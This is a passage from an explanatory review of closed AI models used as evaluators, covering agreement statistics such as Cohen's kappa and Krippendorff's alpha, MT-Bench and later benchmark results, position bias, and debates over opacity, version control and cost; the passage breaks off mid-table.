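# Closed AI models as judges: how well they agree with people, and the problems of opacity, control and cost

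## Closed judges, measures of agreement and the objections to closed judges

An LLM judge is a large language model, the same kind that runs a chatbot, prompted to grade the output of an AI system. It receives a question with one or more answers and returns a score, a ranking, or a pass or fail. Developers use these judges to decide whether a new version of a product is better than the old one, and researchers use them to build leaderboards that rank models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls the practice the dominant way of evaluating language models.

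The judge is often a closed model, which the company that built it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, keeps on its own servers and others use through an interface. Whether a closed judge can replace human raters depends partly on how closely its verdicts match theirs. It also depends on problems that measures of agreement do not cover. Users do not know what the provider trained the model on, cannot stop the provider from changing it, and pay for every call by the amount of text.

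### Pairwise comparison and direct scoring

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that established the method, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two chatbots what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot mostly repeated that the money supply increases. The other explained possible effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4, as judge, wrote a short comparison that called the first reply repetitive and preferred the second.

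Judges tend to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the order, a fault that researchers call position bias. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

In direct scoring, the judge sees only one answer and checks it against a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) mentions a rubric for whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. Under that rubric, an email that has all the right facts but opens with "Hey, quick one" might earn a 2 out of 5. In the paper's set-up, the judge also receives a reference answer that deserves a 5, and it writes out its reasons before giving the score.

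In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs per question and fifty make 1,225. Direct scoring avoids that growth, but a five-point scale can hide small differences between good answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. This matters a good deal for closed judges, because the provider decides when the model changes.

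### What judges replaced

Human raters remain the standard against which researchers test judges, but they are slow and expensive. For one of their two data sets, Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions. Larger efforts need an organisation's support. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA gathered 5,982 expert ratings. They trained the raters on worked examples, ran a pilot of 350 tasks in which they checked every rating, and held weekly review sessions. A developer who tests a new version every few days cannot repeat this process each time.

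Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer that a person wrote. They cost almost nothing to run, but they work poorly on open questions because a good answer may use different words from the reference. If the reference reads "the money supply will increase", then "banks end up with more cash to lend" scores close to zero, while "the money supply will not increase" scores high. According to *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), these metrics characteristically make the first kind of error, rejecting good answers that differ from the reference.

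A language model can recognise a paraphrase and can judge an answer without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had another reason to expect its judgements to resemble people's, since developers had often trained these models on human ratings of answers. They also valued the written explanation that comes with each verdict. A reader can check that explanation against the answers, though it does not prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

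### Closed models, open weights and open training data

There are three kinds of judge, although people often speak only of "open" and "closed" ones. The objections to closed judges apply differently to each kind.

A closed, or proprietary, judge is a model whose provider does not release its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it outputs. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are closed. Users see only the input text, the output text and any settings the provider offers.

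Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight judge, such as one built on Meta's Llama 3.3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3. A research group can run the exact same model again years later, and no company can alter the group's copy. But the developer may have said very little about the training data, which leaves the group no direct way to find out whether that data included the test questions and their answers.

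A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, also release the training data, so outsiders can search it for the test questions. Kim, Shin and colleagues published their own training set along with their judge, Prometheus, but they had GPT-4 write the examples and started from Llama 2, whose original training data Meta has not released. Open weights let researchers keep using the same version of a judge, but checking what it learned from requires the training data too.

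### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. If they match on 85 of 100 answers, raw agreement is 85%. The figure is simple but hard to interpret, because two raters who never read the answers would also match some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw figures from different studies cannot be compared directly. First, chance agreement is higher when there are fewer labels. Raters who choose at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, when one label is much more common than the others, raters who both favour it will often match even if they cannot tell which items deserve it.

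Cohen's kappa subtracts the lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random, at their usual rate for each label. p_e equals the product of the two raters' rates for each label, summed over all labels. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

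The same 85 matches in 100 can mean very different things:

| | Both raters pass half the items | Both raters pass 90% of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17 |
| Share of the human's fails that the judge also fails | 85% | 25% |

The judge in the right-hand column misses three out of four bad answers. A program that passed every item without reading it would have higher raw agreement, at 90%, but a kappa of exactly 0.

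RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is already labelled. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order within each pair, so that "first" and "second" were right about equally often. GPT-5.4 matched 94.0% of the labels with a kappa of 0.879, almost exactly the 0.88 that the kappa formula gives for an even split. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to a dominant category. That may be right, but the two figures imply a chance agreement (p_e) of about 0.51, which two evenly used labels would also produce. The gap points to a dominant label only if the raters had more than two to choose from.

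Han and colleagues interpret kappa using a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but these cut-offs are a convention with no evidence behind them. Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Researchers therefore often use weighted kappa for ordered scores. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, uses quadratic weights, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two scores.

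### Correlation, and the judge that is always too harsh

When a judge gives scores on a long scale, exact matches are rare and many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

In the formula, x is the human score, y is the judge's score for the same item, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the judge's ordering of the items matches the human's. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

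The formula does not show whether a rater is always too strict, because it uses only distances from each rater's own average. Suppose people give five essays 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and a judge gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, which is 20 points fewer each time. The human average is 70 and the judge's is 50, so the distances from the average are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 in both sets. Each sum in the formula comes to 1,000, so r = 1,000 / √(1,000 × 1,000) = 1. Spearman's correlation is also 1, even though the judge and the people never give the same score. If the pass mark is 60, people pass four essays and the judge passes two, and kappa on pass or fail is only 0.29.

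This steady tendency to score low or high is called severity. It does not matter to someone who only wants to know which of several systems is best, provided that one judge scores them all and is equally strict with each. It does harm when there is a pass mark, or when someone compares this year's scores with last year's and the judge has changed in between. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports several measures. Correlations measure agreement on the ranking of systems, the average error in points reveals a constant offset, and kappa measures agreement on pass or fail, which matters in German grading.

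### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. Real rating projects are messier, with five raters, say, who each skipped some items. Krippendorff's alpha handles such data by counting disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, the observers would often agree by chance, so alpha is 0.095, barely above chance level.

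Whoever computes alpha chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so near misses count for little. The choice affects the result. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when the numbers are treated as names, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is stated. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one judge is consistently harsher than another. For the five essays above, with squared differences, it is 0.40.

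### Why human agreement is the yardstick

None of these measures has a natural threshold for acceptable agreement. People disagree about which answer is better, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because they value different things. If two competent raters agree on 80% of items, a judge that agrees with one of them on 80% does as well as the other rater. Researchers therefore compute the same statistic between humans and use it as the baseline for the judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares each judge's kappa with the ten pairwise kappas among five human annotators. Han and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,994 answers, found an average human-human kappa of 0.801, and classed a judge as human-like if its own kappa fell within one standard deviation of that average. This cutoff is unreliable because three raters form only three pairs,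 and a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is a rough estimate.

A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it catches nothing that they missed. Suppose each rater in a large group chooses between two labels and independently gives the majority's verdict on 90% of items. Any two raters then agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with each rater on 90%, because it never departs from the majority as individual raters do.

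When experts barely agree with each other, a judge can match their level of agreement and still be useless, because there is no stable verdict for it to reproduce. Even high agreement does not show that the verdicts are correct. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". For example, a judge and a panel that both favour confident, well-formatted answers can agree in rating false answers highly.

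### The three objections

The 2023 *Prometheus* paper gave the usual objections to closed judges their standard form. Kim, Shin and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean institute KAIST and the internet company Naver, were presenting their own open judge, so they had a reason to argue against closed ones. They acknowledge that proprietary judges have evident merits, then list three disadvantages.

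They call the first objection "closed-source nature". Providers do not disclose how their models work inside, so outside researchers cannot help to improve them as evaluators. Fair evaluation, which they regard as a core principle of academic work, also ends up under the control of a for-profit company. This objection combines two complaints. Nobody outside the company can inspect the judge, and the company may sell products that its own judge grades. An open-weight judge from another large company would ease the first complaint but perhaps not the second.

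The objection to "uncontrolled versioning" is that providers update their models, and users often have no say in when or how. Scores from March and September may then come from different judges, even if both carry the same model name, and a researcher may be unable to reproduce the March result. This would be a problem even if every update made the judge better. In the example of the five essays, a new version that ranked them just as well but marked 20 points lower would make systems scored after the update look worse than those scored before it.

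The third objection is "prohibitive costs". Providers charge for use, so the bill grows with every system, question and repeat. Running each comparison in both orders, as a precaution, doubles the number of calls. Kim, Shin and colleagues put the cost of a modest comparison of models at more than $2,000, and worried most about universities and researchers with small budgets.

Later papers kept the list but changed its emphasis. In 2024 Kim, Suk and colleagues renamed the concerns transparency, controllability and affordability, and tied transparency specifically to unknown training data. That objection is more specific than the original but also broader, because the training data of most open-weight models is unknown too. Li and Sun (2024), in *EasyJudge*, added privacy, because using a closed judge means sending the material to an outside company. For hospital records or unreleased products,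 that alone may rule out a closed judge.

### The case for closed judges

None of the three objections is that closed judges grade badly, and Kim, Shin and colleagues acknowledged that they graded well at the time. In their first experiments, even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, could not apply a custom rubric as well as proprietary models could. On one benchmark, Kim, Suk and colleagues found a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.68 for a GPT-4 version from late 2023 and 0.32 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A defender of closed judges can fairly ask what use a transparent, reproducible judge is if its verdicts are wrong. Prometheus, the open alternative, also depended on a closed model, because GPT-4 wrote its training examples.

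Closed judges are also convenient to use, requiring only an account and a few lines of code. An open model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary desktop graphics card has, so its users have to rent or buy larger machines and keep them running. A small laboratory that judges a few thousand answers a year may spend more on those machines than it would on a provider's fees.

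Kim, Suk and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that proprietary judges are faster and more cost-effective than human raters, and that their scores correlate highly with human ratings. Human panels also share some of the faults that critics find in closed models. Nobody can inspect a rater's reasoning directly, and a research group repeating a study two years later will rarely get the same crowd workers. A defender of closed judges can argue that if these faults do not disqualify human evaluation, they should not disqualify GPT-4. Critics can reply that whoever hires a panel can at least see when its members change, while a provider can change a model without telling anyone.

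The two sides are mostly answering different questions about cost. A closed judge can be far cheaper than a panel of experts but still too expensive for a student who wants to score 100,000 answers. Whether the price is prohibitive depends on what alternatives the student has.

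## Agreement with human preferences between chat answers

In the 2023 study that established the use of AI models as judges, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These are the figures people usually quote for closed judges, and they exclude all ties.

### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, for a test called MT-Bench. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. In one, the chatbot writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then, for the follow-up, rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not tuned for conversation.

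The 58 raters each judged at least 20 questions, for about $35 an hour. They saw the answers without the models' names, and their instructions were close to GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For human-human agreement, they used two different raters. The number of votes behind each figure is in brackets:

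| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, first question | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two raters, first question | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and a rater, follow-up | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
| Two raters, follow-up | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |

*MindTailor* (2026), a paper on chatbots for emotional support, still uses these human figures of 63% and 81% as a benchmark for its own judges.

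A judge that usually sides with the majority matches individual raters more often than they match each other, so GPT-4's lead over the raters does not mean that it judged better than they did. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individual raters with the majority vote. With ties excluded, raters matched the majority 90% of the time on first questions. No judge can match individual raters more often than that, because no verdict matches more of the votes than the majority verdict does. GPT-4's 85% is fairly close to this limit, which is itself inflated because each rater's vote helps decide the majority it is compared with.

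When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not it is right, and the vote changes alone are not enough to tell whether the raters' judgments improved.

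### What leaving out ties does

Some of the drop from 85% to 66% when ties are included occurs because a third label makes agreement by chance less likely. But leaving out ties also removed the comparisons that were hard to judge, which made up 36% of those between GPT-4 and the raters on first questions.

Excluding ties also removed GPT-4's unstable verdicts, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The 85% agreement figure therefore covers only comparisons in which GPT-4 picked the same winner in both orders and the human rater also picked a winner.

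Excluding ties can make weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. Zheng and colleagues also tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Anthropic's Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Excluding ties left 1,944 of GPT-4's 3,066 comparisons but only 1,475 of Claude-v1's 3,062, so Claude-v1's 84% leaves out more than half of the comparisons it judged.

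People also disagree most about ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers, then excluded the one who agreed least with the others. Among the remaining five, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68.

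Whether to leave out ties depends on what the judge is for. Leaving them out matters little when ranking ten chatbots, because a tie barely moves the ranking. But deciding whether a new version is any better than the old one requires a judge that can detect when there is no difference.

### Close contests and lopsided ones

The 85% is also an average over pairs of models, some closely matched and others not. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair, excluding ties, it was about 70% for models with similar win rates and rose to nearly 100% when one model was far stronger.

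The six models form 15 pairs, many of them unevenly matched. When GPT-4 scored single answers out of 10, its own answers averaged 8.99 and LLaMA-13B's averaged 2.61, so almost anyone could pick the winner between those two. A developer comparing this week's version of a chatbot with last week's is judging closely matched versions, so the figure of 70% agreement is more relevant. If the two labels are used equally often, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.40.

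GPT-4's position bias followed the same pattern. Its verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. The bias also varied by subject. In a harder test with two similar answers from the same model, the verdict stayed the same in 86% of cases for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

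A stable verdict can still be wrong. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, in effect copying the mistake in the answer it was judging. It sometimes did this on problems that it solved correctly when asked separately.

### Twenty-one judges on the same votes

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, 13 of them closed, from nine providers on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. They measured agreement with the benchmarks' labels, repeated some runs three to five times to see whether the verdicts stayed the same, and swapped the order of the answers to check for position bias.

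The MT-Bench figures compare 2026 judges with human votes from 2023 on answers from 2023 models. People may judge differently now. The full title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Chatbot Arena votes, refers to rising standards among human evaluators.

The table shows eight of the closed judges. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

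| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement, ties excluded | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
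| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 13.7% | 19.6% |

On MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest kappa, but the differences are small. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a kappa of 0.451, and its GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, has 0.457. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest models in the study, has the lowest kappa of the 21.

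MT-Bench probably separates the judges so poorly because its human votes are so noisy that a better judge would hardly score higher. If the three verdicts are about equally common, the 63% to 67% agreement between two raters in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.51, and GPT-4's 66% to about 0.49. The comparison is rough because Norman and colleagues did not combine both orders for this measurement. Still, the 2026 judges' scores cluster around the level of agreement between people, which GPT-4 had already reached in 2023.

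### JudgeBench and RewardBench

The same 21 judges' kappa scores span a range of 0.60 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.135 on MT-Bench. OpenAI's models have improved on JudgeBench, from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

JudgeBench scores measure how well a judge checks answers, not how often it agrees with human preferences. Each of the benchmark's 350 pairs has a label marking which answer is objectively correct. At a glance, many people would prefer a clearly laid out solution to a probability problem that ends in the wrong number over a terse, correct one, but a judge that did the same would be marked wrong. A judge's score therefore depends partly on whether it can solve the problem itself. GPT-4o picked the correct answer about two-thirds of the time, while random guessing would pick it half the time.

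GPT-4o ranks 8th of 21 on MT-Bench but 18th on JudgeBench. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench would see no reason to prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-4o. That may well be right for rating the tone of a customer-service chatbot, but it would be a serious mistake for marking mathematics.

RewardBench's standard loading script always puts the better answer first, which gives every judge a kappa of 0, so Norman and colleagues had expected the benchmark to be useless for measuring kappa. With the answers shuffled, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. The top seven judges were within 2.7 points of each other, so RewardBench is now more useful for identifying bad judges than for choosing between good ones.

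A judge cannot do well on RewardBench or JudgeBench by favouring long answers. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It was right on 44% of RewardBench pairs and 47% of JudgeBench pairs, both worse than guessing. RewardBench 2 is harder because the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing succeeds only a quarter of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the judges Nandakishore tested, scored 87% on RewardBench and 73% on RewardBench 2.

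### How much of the kappa gap is due to chance

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that every judge's kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement, a gap they call kappa deflation. They attribute it to chance agreement and conclude that raw figures greatly overstate how well judges discriminate. Their numbers only partly support these claims.

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that any pair of figures implies:

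p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the implied chance agreement is (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.69. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels, which would give a chance agreement of 0.33. Even two balanced labels would give only 0.50. To reach 0.69 with two labels, the judge and the raters would each have to favour the same position about 81% of the time. With a raw agreement of 0.849 and a chance agreement of 0.33, kappa would be 0.77, but they report 0.511.

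This is probably because the two figures cover different items. The raw agreement figure leaves out ties, following the 2023 rule, while kappa appears to count them.

JudgeBench's labels contain no ties, but a judge can still call one. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement on JudgeBench than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) and a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). That would be very unlikely if both figures covered the same items and the labels were evenly used. It would happen if Gemini did not choose either answer on about 5% of pairs, and if those pairs counted as misses in kappa but were left out of raw agreement.

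If the same is true of MT-Bench, the two missing figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro can be estimated by assuming that the labels in use are equally common:

| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 0.849 (reported) | about 0.70 (estimated) |
| Ties included | about 0.67 (estimated) | 0.511 (reported) |

All four numbers describe one judge on one benchmark. Of the 34-point gap between the two reported figures, about 18 points come from including ties and 16 from correcting for chance. This split depends somewhat on how often people and the judge call ties. If people called ties on a fifth of the items and the judge never did, chance agreement would be 0.40, and the correction would account for 20 of the 34 points. Either way, ties account for a large part of the "deflation".

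The gap averages about 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the narrowing to labels becoming binary and imbalanced, but imbalance widens the gap, as it did in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which checked a judge against the authors' own labels.

A simpler reason why the gap between raw agreement and kappa is smaller on RewardBench is that judges make fewer mistakes there. When two labels are used equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. The gap is then 1 − p_o, which is the judge's error rate. GPT-5.4 is wrong on 6.0% of RewardBench pairs, and its gap there is 6.2 points.

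Norman and colleagues are right to recommend reporting kappa next to raw agreement, but both figures need to cover the same items. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is a poor result only if the kappa between people is higher.

### Position bias, prompts and reasoning

The order of the answers now rarely changes the verdicts of the best closed judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdict on fewer than 4% of MT-Bench items and about 2% of JudgeBench items when the answers were swapped. Cheaper models do much worse. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. The 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for order effects changed their verdict on an average of 10% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items. The 35% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 is not comparable, because they used pairs of nearly identical answers.

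Running a judge several times does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly consistent between runs, with an alpha of 0.988, but it changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench items and 22% of JudgeBench items when the order of the answers was swapped.

Norman and colleagues also report a "position bias" score, which measures how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer is from one half. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.125 seems inconsistent with its flip rate, because without ties, a judge that flips on 12% of items can score at most 0.06. The flip rates are easier to interpret.

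The bias towards long answers seems to have shrunk. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded lists by repeating each item in other words, and Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, against 9% for GPT-4. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 of the 2026 judges. That seems suspiciously low, because chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons, and better answers are often longer. Norman and colleagues tried only one prompt and one way of measuring length, and they caution against generalising.

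The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) compared several prompt formats on the same answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the evidence-lock format lowered agreement with human preference labels by 3.6 points and made verdicts depend on answer order in 8.1% more of the cases. Another format lowered agreement by 8 points. By comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 differ by only 1.3 points of raw agreement on MT-Bench.

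Norman and colleagues also turned off the hidden reasoning that many recent models do before they answer, so that the judges would be comparable and would not run out of space before giving a verdict. But they could not do this equally for all of them: GPT-5.4 did no reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. The study therefore did not test these judges with their full reasoning, and Gemini had a slight advantage over GPT-5.4.

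The restriction probably matters most on JudgeBench, where a judge has to work out which answer is correct. In the 2023 mathematics trials, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem without seeing the two answers and then received its own solution as a reference. It is less clear that reasoning would help on matters of taste, where there is no solution to work out.

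### Newer judges and newer answers

The answers in MT-Bench come from models including Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, which are now outdated. Closed judges agree with people less often on more recent material.

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, used votes from Search Arena, where people put their own questions to two models that can search the web. Users chose a winner in 3,475 of these contests. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner in 2,298 (66%) and the other model in 1,102. Its agreement rises to 68% if the few contests it called ties are left out. On MT-Bench, also without ties, GPT-4.1's agreement was 83%.

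Several things could explain the drop. The search models were probably closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4.1 also judged each pair in only one order, so the count included verdicts that would have changed if the order were reversed. And each user knew what they had wanted from the question, which the judge had to infer.

Users and GPT-4.1 differed much more over ties. Users called about 32% of all contests a tie, including those where both answers were bad. GPT-4.1 did so in about 4%, so it nearly always named a winner when users had called a tie.

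Agreement was lower still in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human preferences between chatbot answers that contain advertising. With ties as a third label, the best single judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched the human label on 48% to 50% of items. People may have strong and varied feelings about advertising that a general instruction to pick the better answer does not convey.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) tested models released after the April 2026 cut-off of Norman and colleagues, though on longer work than chat answers. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with human annotators on 150 pairs of research ideas. When ties counted as a separate verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with a person 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 65% of the time, while two people agreed only 44% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and a person picked opposite winners in 10% of cases, compared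 with 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and a person, and 10% for two people. Most of the disagreement was again about whether either idea was better. The two judges agreed with each other 82% of the time, much more often than either agreed with a person, so a second closed judge is a weak check on the first.

The newest closed judges compared with human votes in a published study appear to be Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna (November 2026). Researchers already use the GPT-6 models as judges, but they have mostly compared them with other models, which does not show whether people would agree with their verdicts. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) scored GPT-6 Luna against the verdicts of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured how often GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed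 with each other and with older models.

The November study, *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), collected votes on a website where people upload a data set with a question about it, receive two complete reports from unnamed models and choose one. Users cannot vote for a tie, so guessing would give 50% agreement. On 500 of these votes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the user 67.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%, a kappa of roughly 0.33. Only the person who set the task voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed with the first.

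The disagreements also changed the ranking of the 12 models that wrote the reports. Spearman's correlation between the users' ranking and the judge's was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the difference between users and judges is noise, since there were only 500 votes across 12 models, but some is systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the judges did so 57% of the time on average. The judges had a stronger preference than users for reports whose models had run more tools and produced more files.

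In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures while the other was more correct. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the more correct report in 78% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 68%, and users in 41%. Sun and colleagues suggest that judges give more weight to statistical rigour and people to presentation. The judges' written explanations fit this interpretation, but the judges had decided which report was more correct, and no statistician checked those decisions.

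## Agreement with expert raters and across different tasks

MT-Bench tested closed judges on general chat questions, and most of its raters were graduate students. A hospital or a translation company needs to know whether a judge also agrees with doctors or translators. Agreement rates vary so much between tasks that the rate on one is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

### The same judges on twenty data sets

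Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, gathered 20 data sets containing more than 70,000 human-rated items in total and had 11 models rate the same items. Where they could, they gave the models the same instructions as the human raters. They named the collection JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench, the set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels.

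The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, which ranked first on more of the data sets than any other model. For data sets where several people rated each item, the last column shows how well a single person matched the group's combined ratings.

| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
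|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a medical answer is safe | kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of English–German translations | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of replies in topical conversations | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |

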